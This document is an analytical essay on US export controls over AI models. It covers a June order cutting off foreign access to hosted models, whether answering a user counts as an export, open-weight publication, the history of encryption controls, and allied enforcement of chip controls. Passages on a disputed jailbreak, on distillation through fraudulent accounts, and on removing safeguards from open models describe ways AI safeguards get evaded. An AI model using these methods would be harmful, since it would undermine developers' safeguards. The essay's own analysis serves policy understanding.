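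### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Fable and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled. Anthropic was not a party to the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the complaint argued that no export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint also argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law behind American sanctions.

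Legion had to argue that the government had gone beyond its powers, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review. A challenger cannot win just by showing that officials reasoned badly or ignored evidence.

Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, objected that an agency could shut off commercial services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on any of the arguments, so the case left the government's claim to control access unresolved. American courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur, but only if the plaintiff continues the case. Another eighteen-day order could therefore escape review in the same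 way.

### Whether an answer is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Officials had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that those letters required licences for dealings with particular customers, and calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. Kessler said that such letters, unlike ordinary licences, do not need formal approval from other departments, and that this one had no interagency review.

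One of the two legal provisions the letter relied on, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A hospital in France is not such a service, but the government could reply that a Russian agent can rent a server in France and use a false name, so the risk exists wherever Anthropic has users. That argument supports strict identity checks on foreign users, but it does much less to explain why French citizens in Ohio needed a licence.

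Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and its example of such a control is notice to a single company, which suits an urgent letter. But the power covers only technologies that the government has identified through the interagency process, with public comment, that the same section requires. If no earlier process had identified models like Fable, Kessler's testimony makes this legal basis harder to defend.

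Even if both provisions applied, the government would still have to show that letting someone use a model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case against. Inside the United States, a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code to a foreign person. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, since it reveals nothing about the technology. Someone who uses Fable receives answers but never sees the weights, architecture or code, just as a customer who orders a machined part does not receive the machine tool. BIS had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

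The essay also draws an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code, the version that machines run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a determined engineer can work back from object code to source code. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make object code a release, the possibility of extracting a model's abilities from its answers should not make each answer a release.

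Mayer Brown takes the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that Congress thinks BIS cannot currently regulate remote use. The bill is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators often pass bills to resolve legal uncertainty. China's draft rules explicitly state that serving foreigners over a network is not a technology export.

The government's best argument depends on what it says it was controlling. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three possibilities.

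| What the control covers | Whom it affects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and any copies in data centres abroad | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | Foreigners who receive such an answer | The letter named no controlled item that the answers would help to develop |
| All use of the model | Every foreign user | Use alone may not release any technology |

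Export controls apply most easily to model weights, because the file is itself technology. The most promising way to reach users of a hosted model is a rule about dangerous answers. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, including some hacking tools, so an answer explaining how to build one could itself be controlled technology. Anthropic would clearly have released that technology, since the user can read the answer. On this view, the ban on all foreign use was a precaution, justified if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop such answers. Whether they could be trusted depends on the disputed evidence about the jailbreak.

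Harvard Law Review objects that the letter controlled the models as a whole without mentioning particular answers or the items those answers might help build. The objection is convincing against this letter, but a better-drafted letter could avoid it. A court would probably find a ban on all foreign use hard to reconcile with the text and the agency's past opinions, though judges often defer to the government on national security.

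### Distillation

The government also argues that a user can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. In this process, called distillation, the user sends a large set of questions to the stronger model, records the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model does not contain the first one's weights and is usually weaker, but it can acquire much of the first one's skill for far less than the original cost.

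Anthropic announced in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of about four bytes each, they totaled 64 gigabytes, about 3 per cent of the size of a 2-terabyte file of weights, and would have cost $400,000 at $25 per million tokens. Each account sent an average of 667 questions, or about seven a day over three months, which is no more than an ordinary office worker might ask.

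None of the usual checks works well against distillation. Customs officers have no object to inspect, and guards at the data centre see no missing file. Each exchange is a service the provider meant to sell, and the loss comes only from the exchanges taken together. As with chip smuggling, partial enforcement still helps. A developer that blocks nine-tenths of a copier's questions leaves it with far fewer answers to learn from.

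On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). They have a point, since developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller ones and the method is not itself illegal. The complaint is about false accounts and breaches of the contracts in which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors.

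The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had closed some of the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody outside the companies can easily separate the effect of distillation from the effect of their own research, and a company that distils still needs chips to train the new model.

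A provider has better evidence of copying than any official because it keeps a record of the questions. It can look for accounts that share payment cards or network addresses, start work at the same moment, or switch together to a newly released model. Thousands of accounts that work systematically through programming exercises, or repeatedly ask the model to write out its reasoning, are more likely to be collecting training data than using the answers. Anthropic described finding copying campaigns through such patterns. Mistakes are likely, however, because firms that test AI products also send long lists of similar questions.

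Companies can hide behind resellers, which buy many accounts and pass on questions from customers the provider never sees. Anthropic did not serve China, and since September 2025 it had also refused Chinese-controlled companies wherever they were based, but fraudulent accounts still got through. Like the declarations that chip buyers make, these rules stopped honest customers more reliably than dishonest ones.

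Providers can also watermark their models' answers by making slight, secret adjustments to word choice that a detector can find later. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed that a model trained partly on watermarked text can pick up traces of the watermark. They detected these traces with high confidence in an open-weight model when only 5 per cent of its training text was watermarked. A provider could therefore gather evidence that a published Chinese model was trained on its answers, but only after the copying had happened, and a copier could weaken the trace by rewording the answers first.

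Distillation makes the government's reading of "release" more plausible than the comparison with object code suggests. Reverse engineering a program is slow, but the September advisory describes extraction already happening on a large scale. Even so, distillation justifies narrower controls than those in the June letter. It takes thousands or millions of answers, so it would support a limit on bulk use or a duty to identify heavy users, but it gives no reason to require a licence before a lawyer in Toronto can ask one question. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military-intelligence use.

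### From one letter to a standing arrangement

The June letter came ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing of new models. The order lets developers give the government access up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who get the model early. It states that it is not intended to create a compulsory licence. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not use the voluntary process.

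In late June, on the day Anthropic received its partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had intended a general launch. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) cites an Axios report that the administration approved the wider launch on 8 July.

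In mid-July, CNBC reported that the government had begun to decide which organisations could have early access. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic had previously chosen its own partners for Glasswing, and OpenAI had done the same for a similar programme called Daybreak. Both lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. Quartz (2026) reported that a central body in a new programme called Gold Eagle would handle the approvals.

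A fuller framework followed on 4 August, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to it at a White House meeting. The administration did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what thresholds it used or who the trusted partners were. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that it was still secret on 6 October, when Democrats in Congress were pressing the White House for answers. A week later, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

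Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. His employer is close to the Democratic Party, and he accepts that some future administration might reasonably have restricted Mythos too. His argument about incentives is still persuasive, because a company that has watched a rival lose its two best products for eighteen days has reason to comply with a request even without a written rule. Sacks's supporters could answer that the government has approved every launch it is known to have reviewed, and that a formal licensing law would burden small developers more. This is hard to check because outsiders do not see the requests that companies accept without complaint.

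The arrangement can work as an export control on foreign users that nobody has to announce. If officials strike a Japanese bank from a partner list, the developer never offers the bank the model, and the bank has no licence refusal to appeal.

### Control through local intermediaries

The law professors Jack Goldsmith, who reviewed Krasner's book, and Tim Wu had already explained how a government can do this in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). They argued that borders still matter on the internet because it depends on companies with offices, staff and bank accounts inside some state's territory. States rarely need to catch every user, because they can press internet providers, search engines or payment companies to do the policing. The control can be imperfect as long as evading it takes more trouble than most people will accept.

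Their main example resembles the June episode. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to stop users in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo protested that it could not tell who was French. Three experts consulted by the court estimated that the company could correctly locate about 70 per cent of users in France from their network addresses, and nearly 90 per cent if it also asked users for their nationality. Yahoo, which had a French subsidiary whose assets the court could seize, soon removed the items from its auctions everywhere.

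Yahoo and Anthropic both applied to all users a rule that was about only some of them. But the court in Yahoo's case accepted a filter that would miss one user in ten, and gave the company three months to build it. Anthropic had to comply at once, and the letter set no acceptable error rate. If Lutnick had allowed a month and accepted ordinary precautions, Anthropic could probably have kept the models running for most Americans while turning away most foreigners.

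The theory also explains why Washington had so much power over Anthropic. France could threaten only a branch of Yahoo, while Anthropic's headquarters, managers and main assets are in the United States. Other states have much less power over the company. Britain could block Anthropic's service to its own residents, but it could not easily make the company serve them after Washington had refused to allow it. Washington cannot do to Moonshot what it did to Anthropic, so foreign users still have a substitute. Under Goldsmith and Wu's mechanism, a state can control the companies within its reach, but it can control users only to the extent that those companies are hard to replace.

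If control means the ability to bring about an intended outcome, the June order was strong but crude. One letter, delivered on a Friday afternoon, made two leading models unavailable worldwide that night, without an inspector or a court. No control on chips has worked nearly so quickly. The order also secured changes to Anthropic's safeguards and a promise of earlier government testing, which officials had asked for and failed to get. But it could not separate the people it was meant to exclude from everyone else, so for two weeks the organisations that used Mythos to defend their own networks lost it too.

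In Krasner's terms, when border control fails, the state usually has undisputed authority but too little control. Here the government had nearly complete control over the company, but its authority was in doubt. The episode supports the prediction that control over hosted models moves to the firms that hold them, since nobody tried to filter the network. It fits less well with the prediction that legal claims go further than enforcement. The claim to sort the world's users by nationality went beyond what anyone could do, but it led to too much enforcement rather than too little.

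A cruder control may also lose its effect sooner, because it may push customers to models hosted elsewhere, where Washington can no longer cut them off. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who found it absurd to allow exports of advanced chips to China while cutting off Britain from American models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies might conclude that they should not depend on American AI. The American degradation of GPS had a similar effect.

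## Controlling weights that have been published

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models on machines it controlled. A developer that has published its weights can't cut off access this way, since anyone with the file can run the model without the developer's help. The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it tried to keep strong encryption software away from foreigners.

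### How the encryption controls ended

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. For much of the 1990s, American companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. A computer testing a million keys a second could try them all in under 13 days. Trying every 56-bit key, the length in the government's standard at the time, would take it about 2,300 years. Netscape therefore offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners one with 40-bit keys.

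In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a strong email encryption program, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. US export rules exempted printed source code but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later volunteers in Europe legally rebuilt a newer version by scanning more than 6,000 printed pages of its source code.

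The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a doctoral student he had written Snuffle, a method for turning a one-way hash function, a kind of program that anyone could export, into an encryption system that needed an export licence. Its source code filled less than four printed pages. The State Department told him that he needed a licence even for the paper describing his method, though it later dropped that requirement. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one.

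That ruling did not become a lasting precedent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit (1999) agreed to rehear the case before a larger bench and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein recounts on his website, cr.yp.to, that the trial court later dismissed his case as not ripe, meaning not yet ready for a decision.

*Revisions to Encryption Items* (Bureau of Export Administration, now BIS, 2000) let companies sell encryption of any key length to private customers in most countries after a technical review. Anyone could post freely available source code on the internet after emailing the bureau a copy or the code's web address. Sales of many products to foreign governments still needed a licence, and seven states, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea, remained off limits. According to USIA (2000), foreign employees of American computer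 companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption in the United States. In June 2026, Anthropic's foreign staff lost their access under the opposite rule.

PGP had been abroad for more than eight years before the government gave way, so copying alone did not end the controls. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, so the limits still affected them. But by 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, and American companies were losing sales to them. Online shopping also needed strong encryption. The bureau promised to keep American exporters from being disadvantaged if the European Union freed its own trade in encryption. The White House announced the new policy four months after Bernstein's victory, and fear of a final defeat in court may have contributed. But the government had already been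 relaxing the limits for several years, and commerce and foreign competition probably mattered most.

Copying is a bigger problem for weights than it was for PGP, because a downloaded file doesn't have to be scanned or rebuilt. Foreign supply matters too, but fewer suppliers can provide it. A competent programmer could write encryption software from a published paper, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which governments can restrict. There is also commercial pressure. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter of 24 July 2026, compares open models to the open-source software on which most of the internet depends. The parallel with encryption is least certain in the courts, because nobody reads weights as programmers read source code.

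### Publication as the last moment of control

The EAR do not cover unclassified technology or software that has been published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. The January 2025 classification for weights kept this exclusion (quoted in Gomes), so it did not cover any open-weight model. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that closed models built on open ones were controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher.

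BIS wrote the exclusion for published material into its regulations and could narrow it. It did this for encryption in the 1990s, which is why Bernstein needed a licence to post four pages of code online. When the agency released public source code from these controls in 2000, it gave up a claim it could no longer enforce. This history is evidence against the prediction that legal claims grow faster than the means of enforcing them, and it fits Krasner's remark that rulers sometimes abandon a subject they cannot manage.

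The exclusion can also encourage publication. The 2025 rule would have covered weights that foreign laboratories trained on American chips, unless the laboratories published them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave countries facing American limits on chips a reason to support open models. A laboratory in Riyadh could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model, which would have made it available to the users Washington most wanted to exclude.

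After publication, a government would have to find every copy. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded Kimi K3 before officials order its deletion, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that no copy remains is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about one in 23,000.

Two earlier attempts at withdrawal failed in this way. After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent websites takedown notices, but people kept sharing the file. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order barring the hacker magazine *2600* from posting DeCSS, a short program that unlocked films on DVDs. Nobody doubted the court's authority over the magazine, yet the program stayed easy to find, and people printed it on T-shirts. Both cases support the prediction that nobody can reverse publication, although neither involved a government using all its powers against a leading model.

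### The points of control that remain

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A government can act on the developer before release, on the companies that store or run the model, and on the supply of chips.

Acting before release is by far the strongest option, because one company then has the only copies. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* describes a staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access while looking for problems, and a requirement to get a licence from an agency before publication. The United States could impose either on an American developer, but only Beijing could impose them on Moonshot. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* concludes that Chinese officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable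 risk, since they could have stopped it but didn't. Even their October draft would license such releases automatically.

Sites that host the files are easy to find. Hugging Face is an American company and could remove a model within a day if Washington ordered it to. That would inconvenience casual users, but others could turn to Alibaba's similar site, ModelScope, or to BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another. Checking every downloader's nationality would not help much, because one approved person could pass the file to a thousand others. An article in Just Security likewise described export controls on open models as porous and likely to reduce American influence.

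Cloud providers offer more control over very large models. Kimi K3 would need at least ten of the GB300's processors just to load, so most users must rent machines or pay a company that already runs it. That company can see who its customers are and refuse them, which supports the argument in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) that firms providing access are often best placed to prevent misuse. Washington can order Amazon or Microsoft to refuse customers, but a customer in Jakarta can use Alibaba's cloud. Control through cloud providers also fails for small models, which run on a laptop.

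Chip controls cannot recall a published model, but they limit how widely foreign users can run it, as they would with a stolen one. They can also delay the next model. Moonshot predicted in November that it would release models more slowly if it lost the chips it rents abroad, and no control on files could cause that delay in open weights. For a government worried about foreign open models, the supply of chips is therefore the most useful of these points of control, though restricting it works slowly and affects every use of the chips.

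### The strongest open models are Chinese

The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day of its release on 16 July, Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for front-end web coding. It was the first Chinese model to do so. According to AKE Group's *China* (2026), independent evaluators ranked K3 third among model families on several broader, combined benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on 3 December K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best closed models, all American, were still some months ahead.

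A licence requirement for American open models would therefore achieve little at present, because foreign users denied a model weaker than K3.1 Pro could download K3.1 Pro instead. The requirement would matter only if an American developer wanted to publish a clearly stronger model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalising open models at home would hand leadership in them to other countries. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also opposed controls on open models in August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

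The United States has no direct means of stopping a Chinese company from publishing model weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) lists the lack of American legal tools for controlling published weights among China's reasons for supporting them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) discusses options under consideration in Washington: the Entity List, liability for companies that host Chinese models, and sanctions. Adding a developer to the Entity List would cut it off from American chips and software, but would not stop anyone from downloading its models. Hosting liability would restrict what enters the United States, so it would mostly affect Americans and have little effect on users in other countries, such as Brazil.

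A control on a closed model's weights loses its value once an open model is equally capable, as does a stolen copy. The lag between open and closed models therefore limits what the control can achieve. If the lag is six months, even a perfect control keeps foreign users only six months behind. If progress becomes twice as fast and the lag stays the same, foreign users miss twice as much progress in those six months.

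Estimates of the lag depend on what people are measuring. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2026) finds that open models catch up with closed ones within months. The Chinese AI founders whom Cheung and Wang cite put their country about two years behind and blame its shortage of computing power. Both could be right, since a company can match a model released months earlier on common benchmarks without having enough chips to train the next generation. The gap also varies by task. Kimi K3 was close to the top in web programming but trailed the leading American models badly in the government test of a simulated attack.

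Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, concludes that export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads. Even a few months can help companies that defend computer networks, because they can use a closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an open model of similar ability, as Anthropic intended with Project Glasswing. That time is much less useful to a government that hopes to preserve a permanent military advantage.

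### Limiting what the model can do

A developer can also publish its weights while trying to leave out a dangerous ability. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. This is probably because much of the skill comes from a general ability to read and write code, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

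Removing material before training may work better for dangers that depend on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for a model with 6.9 billion weights. The model's other abilities hardly suffered, and it resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. It could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in a question. Özcan and colleagues note that people can remove safeguards from open models, so protection that survives retraining is much more valuable than a refusal added at the end.

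Content limits apply equally to foreigners and citizens. They don't require anyone to identify users or watch a border, and they remain in each copy until somebody retrains it. But the developer decides how much to remove, and a government needs its own tests to know whether the result is safe. A filter that only makes a dangerous ability harder to recover still has some effect on every user, and an export control would have to be almost perfect to achieve as much.

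### Free speech and security

Requiring a licence to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, meaning rules that require official permission before publication. In Bernstein's case the Ninth Circuit held that source code deserved this protection because cryptographers used it to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The majority rejected the argument that code loses all protection because it can make a computer do something. It made no difference that the rules covered only exports, because posting on the internet counted as an export and the right at stake was Bernstein's own right to speak.

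The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool, which most people wanted to use and very few could read. His argument is stronger for weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) distinguishes source code, which people use to express ideas to each other, from weights, which function mainly as instructions for a machine. Kimi K3's weights would fill 2.8 billion pages at a thousand numbers a page, and no reader could learn the model's method from them. Researchers study weights to work out how models behave, so publication has some value as communication, but most people download weights to run the model.

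An article in Lawfare defends the opposite view, that language models are pure speech and that judges should apply the strictest test to laws restricting them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between, doubting that a model's answers are communication between people but accepting that weights may have some protection. The DeCSS ruling also points to a middle position, because the judges accepted that the program was speech but upheld the ban on the grounds that the law targeted what the program did.

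Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should have First Amendment protections either way. Those protections could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required licensors to decide within a short fixed period, courts to review the decision promptly, and the government to go to court and prove its case if it wanted to stop publication. The encryption rules failed this test because officials had ninety days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who faced no deadline, and the regulations allowed no judicial review of the final decision.

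The powers BIS used in June would do little better if the agency applied them to publication. Lutnick's letter had no end date, the 2018 Act rules out most ordinary review, and a company would have to bring the challenge itself. A licence that met the Freedman requirements might give government testers thirty days with a model, after which the developer could publish unless officials persuaded a judge to block the release. The judge could examine secret evidence in private. Officials would lose some speed and discretion, but they would still have the chance to stop a release they could show to be dangerous.

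The security argument for such a power is that publication cannot be undone. American law usually prefers to punish harmful speech afterwards, but fining a developer does not retrieve its model from a laboratory that is using it to design a pathogen. NTIA gives the example of models trained on biological data, where restrictions could make weapons harder to produce. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* adds that government reviews are of little use if a developer can publish a model that has failed them. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es, opposes broad restrictions but would allow officials to block a release on extraordinary evidence, if nothing else could prevent a serious danger in time.

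In 1979 an American federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper in Wisconsin published similar information. An injunction against an American developer could become pointless in the same way if similar open models were available from abroad. Anthropic argued in July 2026 that the main danger was powerful models in the hands of authoritarian governments, whether or not the weights were published, and that the worst might be one trained secretly for the Chinese army. If so, requiring a licence to publish weights addresses only a small part of the problem.

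The free-speech argument is strong against an open-ended licensing requirement for all weights, but much weaker against a short delay in publishing one model that is well ahead of anything already public. The security argument is strongest in that second case. No court has yet ruled on either argument as it applies to weights, and American developers have had less reason to sue while their best models stay closed.

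### States that depend on open weights

Governments that cannot train a leading model have reason to prefer one they can download. Washington cut Britain off from Fable in one night, but nobody can do that to a British company running Kimi K3 on its own machines. Competitors saw an opportunity. According to an article in Lawfare, the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.2 openly just after the June order, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of export control risk. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open weights to control their own fate.

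These states remain dependent on whoever publishes the next model. Sharma compares China's approach, giving away the weights and then selling cloud services and other products around them, to the way Huawei sold telecoms networks. A government can keep using its copy after the supply stops, but in a year that copy may be far behind, and the government's own programmers may not be able to improve it. The October draft made this risk more concrete. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open models. It also cites a Reuters report from July that the Chinese commerce ministry had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, including a ban on public release.

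If Beijing did stop new releases, the existing files would stay in circulation, but an American control on closed models would become more valuable. Foreign users would have no newer open model to turn to, and open models would fall further behind closed ones each month until another developer filled the gap. American officials could not count on this, because the control's effectiveness would depend on a Chinese ministry that could allow publication again whenever that suited China better.

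## Getting other states to help enforce the control

Chips smuggled to China usually pass through a third country, whose customs officers can open crates that American inspectors never see. The United States therefore needs help from other governments. Krasner's account of why states cooperate partly explains how the United States has sought that help, though the bargains differ from the ones he described.

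### Trading autonomy for control

A state that cannot manage a flow alone can use its international legal sovereignty, which includes the right to make agreements with other states, to set up a joint authority or accept outside rules. It gives up some Westphalian sovereignty by doing so, because outsiders then make some decisions inside its territory, but it may gain some control over the flow.

Krasner gives the euro as an example. Before the euro, France could legally set its own interest rates, but in practice it had to follow Germany's or money would leave the country. Under the euro, France lost that legal freedom but gained a vote in the central bank that sets rates for both countries.

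Chip controls reverse this pattern, because one state gives up autonomy and another gains control. Malaysia has little security interest of its own in keeping Nvidia's chips out of China. It would have to pay for inspections and lose some business to enforce an American policy, so Washington has to offer it something or threaten it.

Krasner's 1999 book distinguishes contracts, which leave every party better off, from coercion, in which a stronger state threatens a weaker one with sanctions and leaves it worse off whether it gives in or not. In *Foreign Policy* he adds that any treaty is legitimate "provided that it has not been coerced". He also observes that, with a few exceptions, weak states accepted international rules on the treatment of their minorities because strong states wanted those rules.

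Whether a deal is a contract or coercion depends on what the government would have had without it. The United Arab Emirates' deal is closer to a contract. Its main AI company, G42, removed Chinese equipment from its systems to win American investment and chips, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest processors to G42, with security and reporting conditions. Malaysia's case is closer to coercion, since its companies could buy the same chips without a licence until November 2026.

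### CoCom, Toshiba and Wassenaar

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom was based in Paris, had no founding treaty, and eventually had seventeen members, including Japan and most of NATO. Members agreed on common lists of goods, and a member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to the bloc. Each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

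CoCom had an advantage that the chip controls lack, which was its members' shared fear of the Soviet army. Even so, the United States backed it with threats, and a 1951 law allowed Washington to end aid to allies that shipped embargoed goods. Cooperation weakened where aims differed. The allies restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain dropped the extra restrictions on its own and others followed.

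In the best-known breach, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, shipped large milling machines to a Soviet shipyard between 1982 and 1984. The machines could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied their computer controls. Toshiba Machine had described a simpler, permitted machine in its licence application, and the Japanese trade ministry believed it. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985. The ministry asked Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and reported no violation. It reversed its position in 1987 under American pressure.

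Congress then barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred the American government from buying from their parent companies. Japan raised its maximum prison sentence for such offences from three years to five and hired more licensing staff. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so it is disputed how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. But the threat of losing American customers clearly changed Japanese enforcement.

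The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, is much looser. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods and exchange some information about sales and refusals, but each decides for itself what to license. The lists change only by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block additions. China is not a member, and none of the five countries in the November rule was one when membership reached 42 in 2017.

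Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is outside the multilateral export control regimes because few governments recognise it as a state. In Krasner's terms, it has very little international legal sovereignty, although it governs itself effectively. It cooperates through its own law. In June 2025, for example, it added Huawei and the Chinese chip maker SMIC to its list of restricted customers.

The American thresholds for AI chips never became a Wassenaar rule. Singapore's law on strategic goods follows the lists of multilateral arrangements, so Singaporean customs officers cannot enforce a control that Washington adopts alone unless Singapore passes a law of its own.

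### The November licences

Under the November 2026 rule, the commerce secretary can extend the licence requirement beyond Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also promises to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and lists possible penalties for them, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. Companies and people could be put on the Entity List or face temporary export bans.

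Because of the exemption for American-owned companies, an American cloud company in Johor can keep receiving chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. The exemption makes sense for enforcement, because American officials can reach the parent company's managers and assets. But it means the United States is asking the Malaysian government to help police a rule that puts Malaysian companies at a disadvantage in their own country.

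The rule's summary describes penalties for governments that tolerate evasion but no way for a country to get off the list. A government that hires a hundred customs inspectors cannot know whether its companies will regain easier access to chips. It still has a reason to be seen acting, so announcements of raids and seizures may increase faster than effective inspection. A published standard, such as a registry of imported chips and a minimum number of random checks, would give governments a definite target.

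Krasner suggests that states accept American-sponsored arrangements anyway partly because the openness of the American political system leads them to expect some influence over it. Protests from partners helped end the January 2025 rule, and the new rule is open for public comment. But the new rule took effect before the comment period began, so this time partners are asking for changes to a control that already applies to them.

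### Singapore prosecutes fraud

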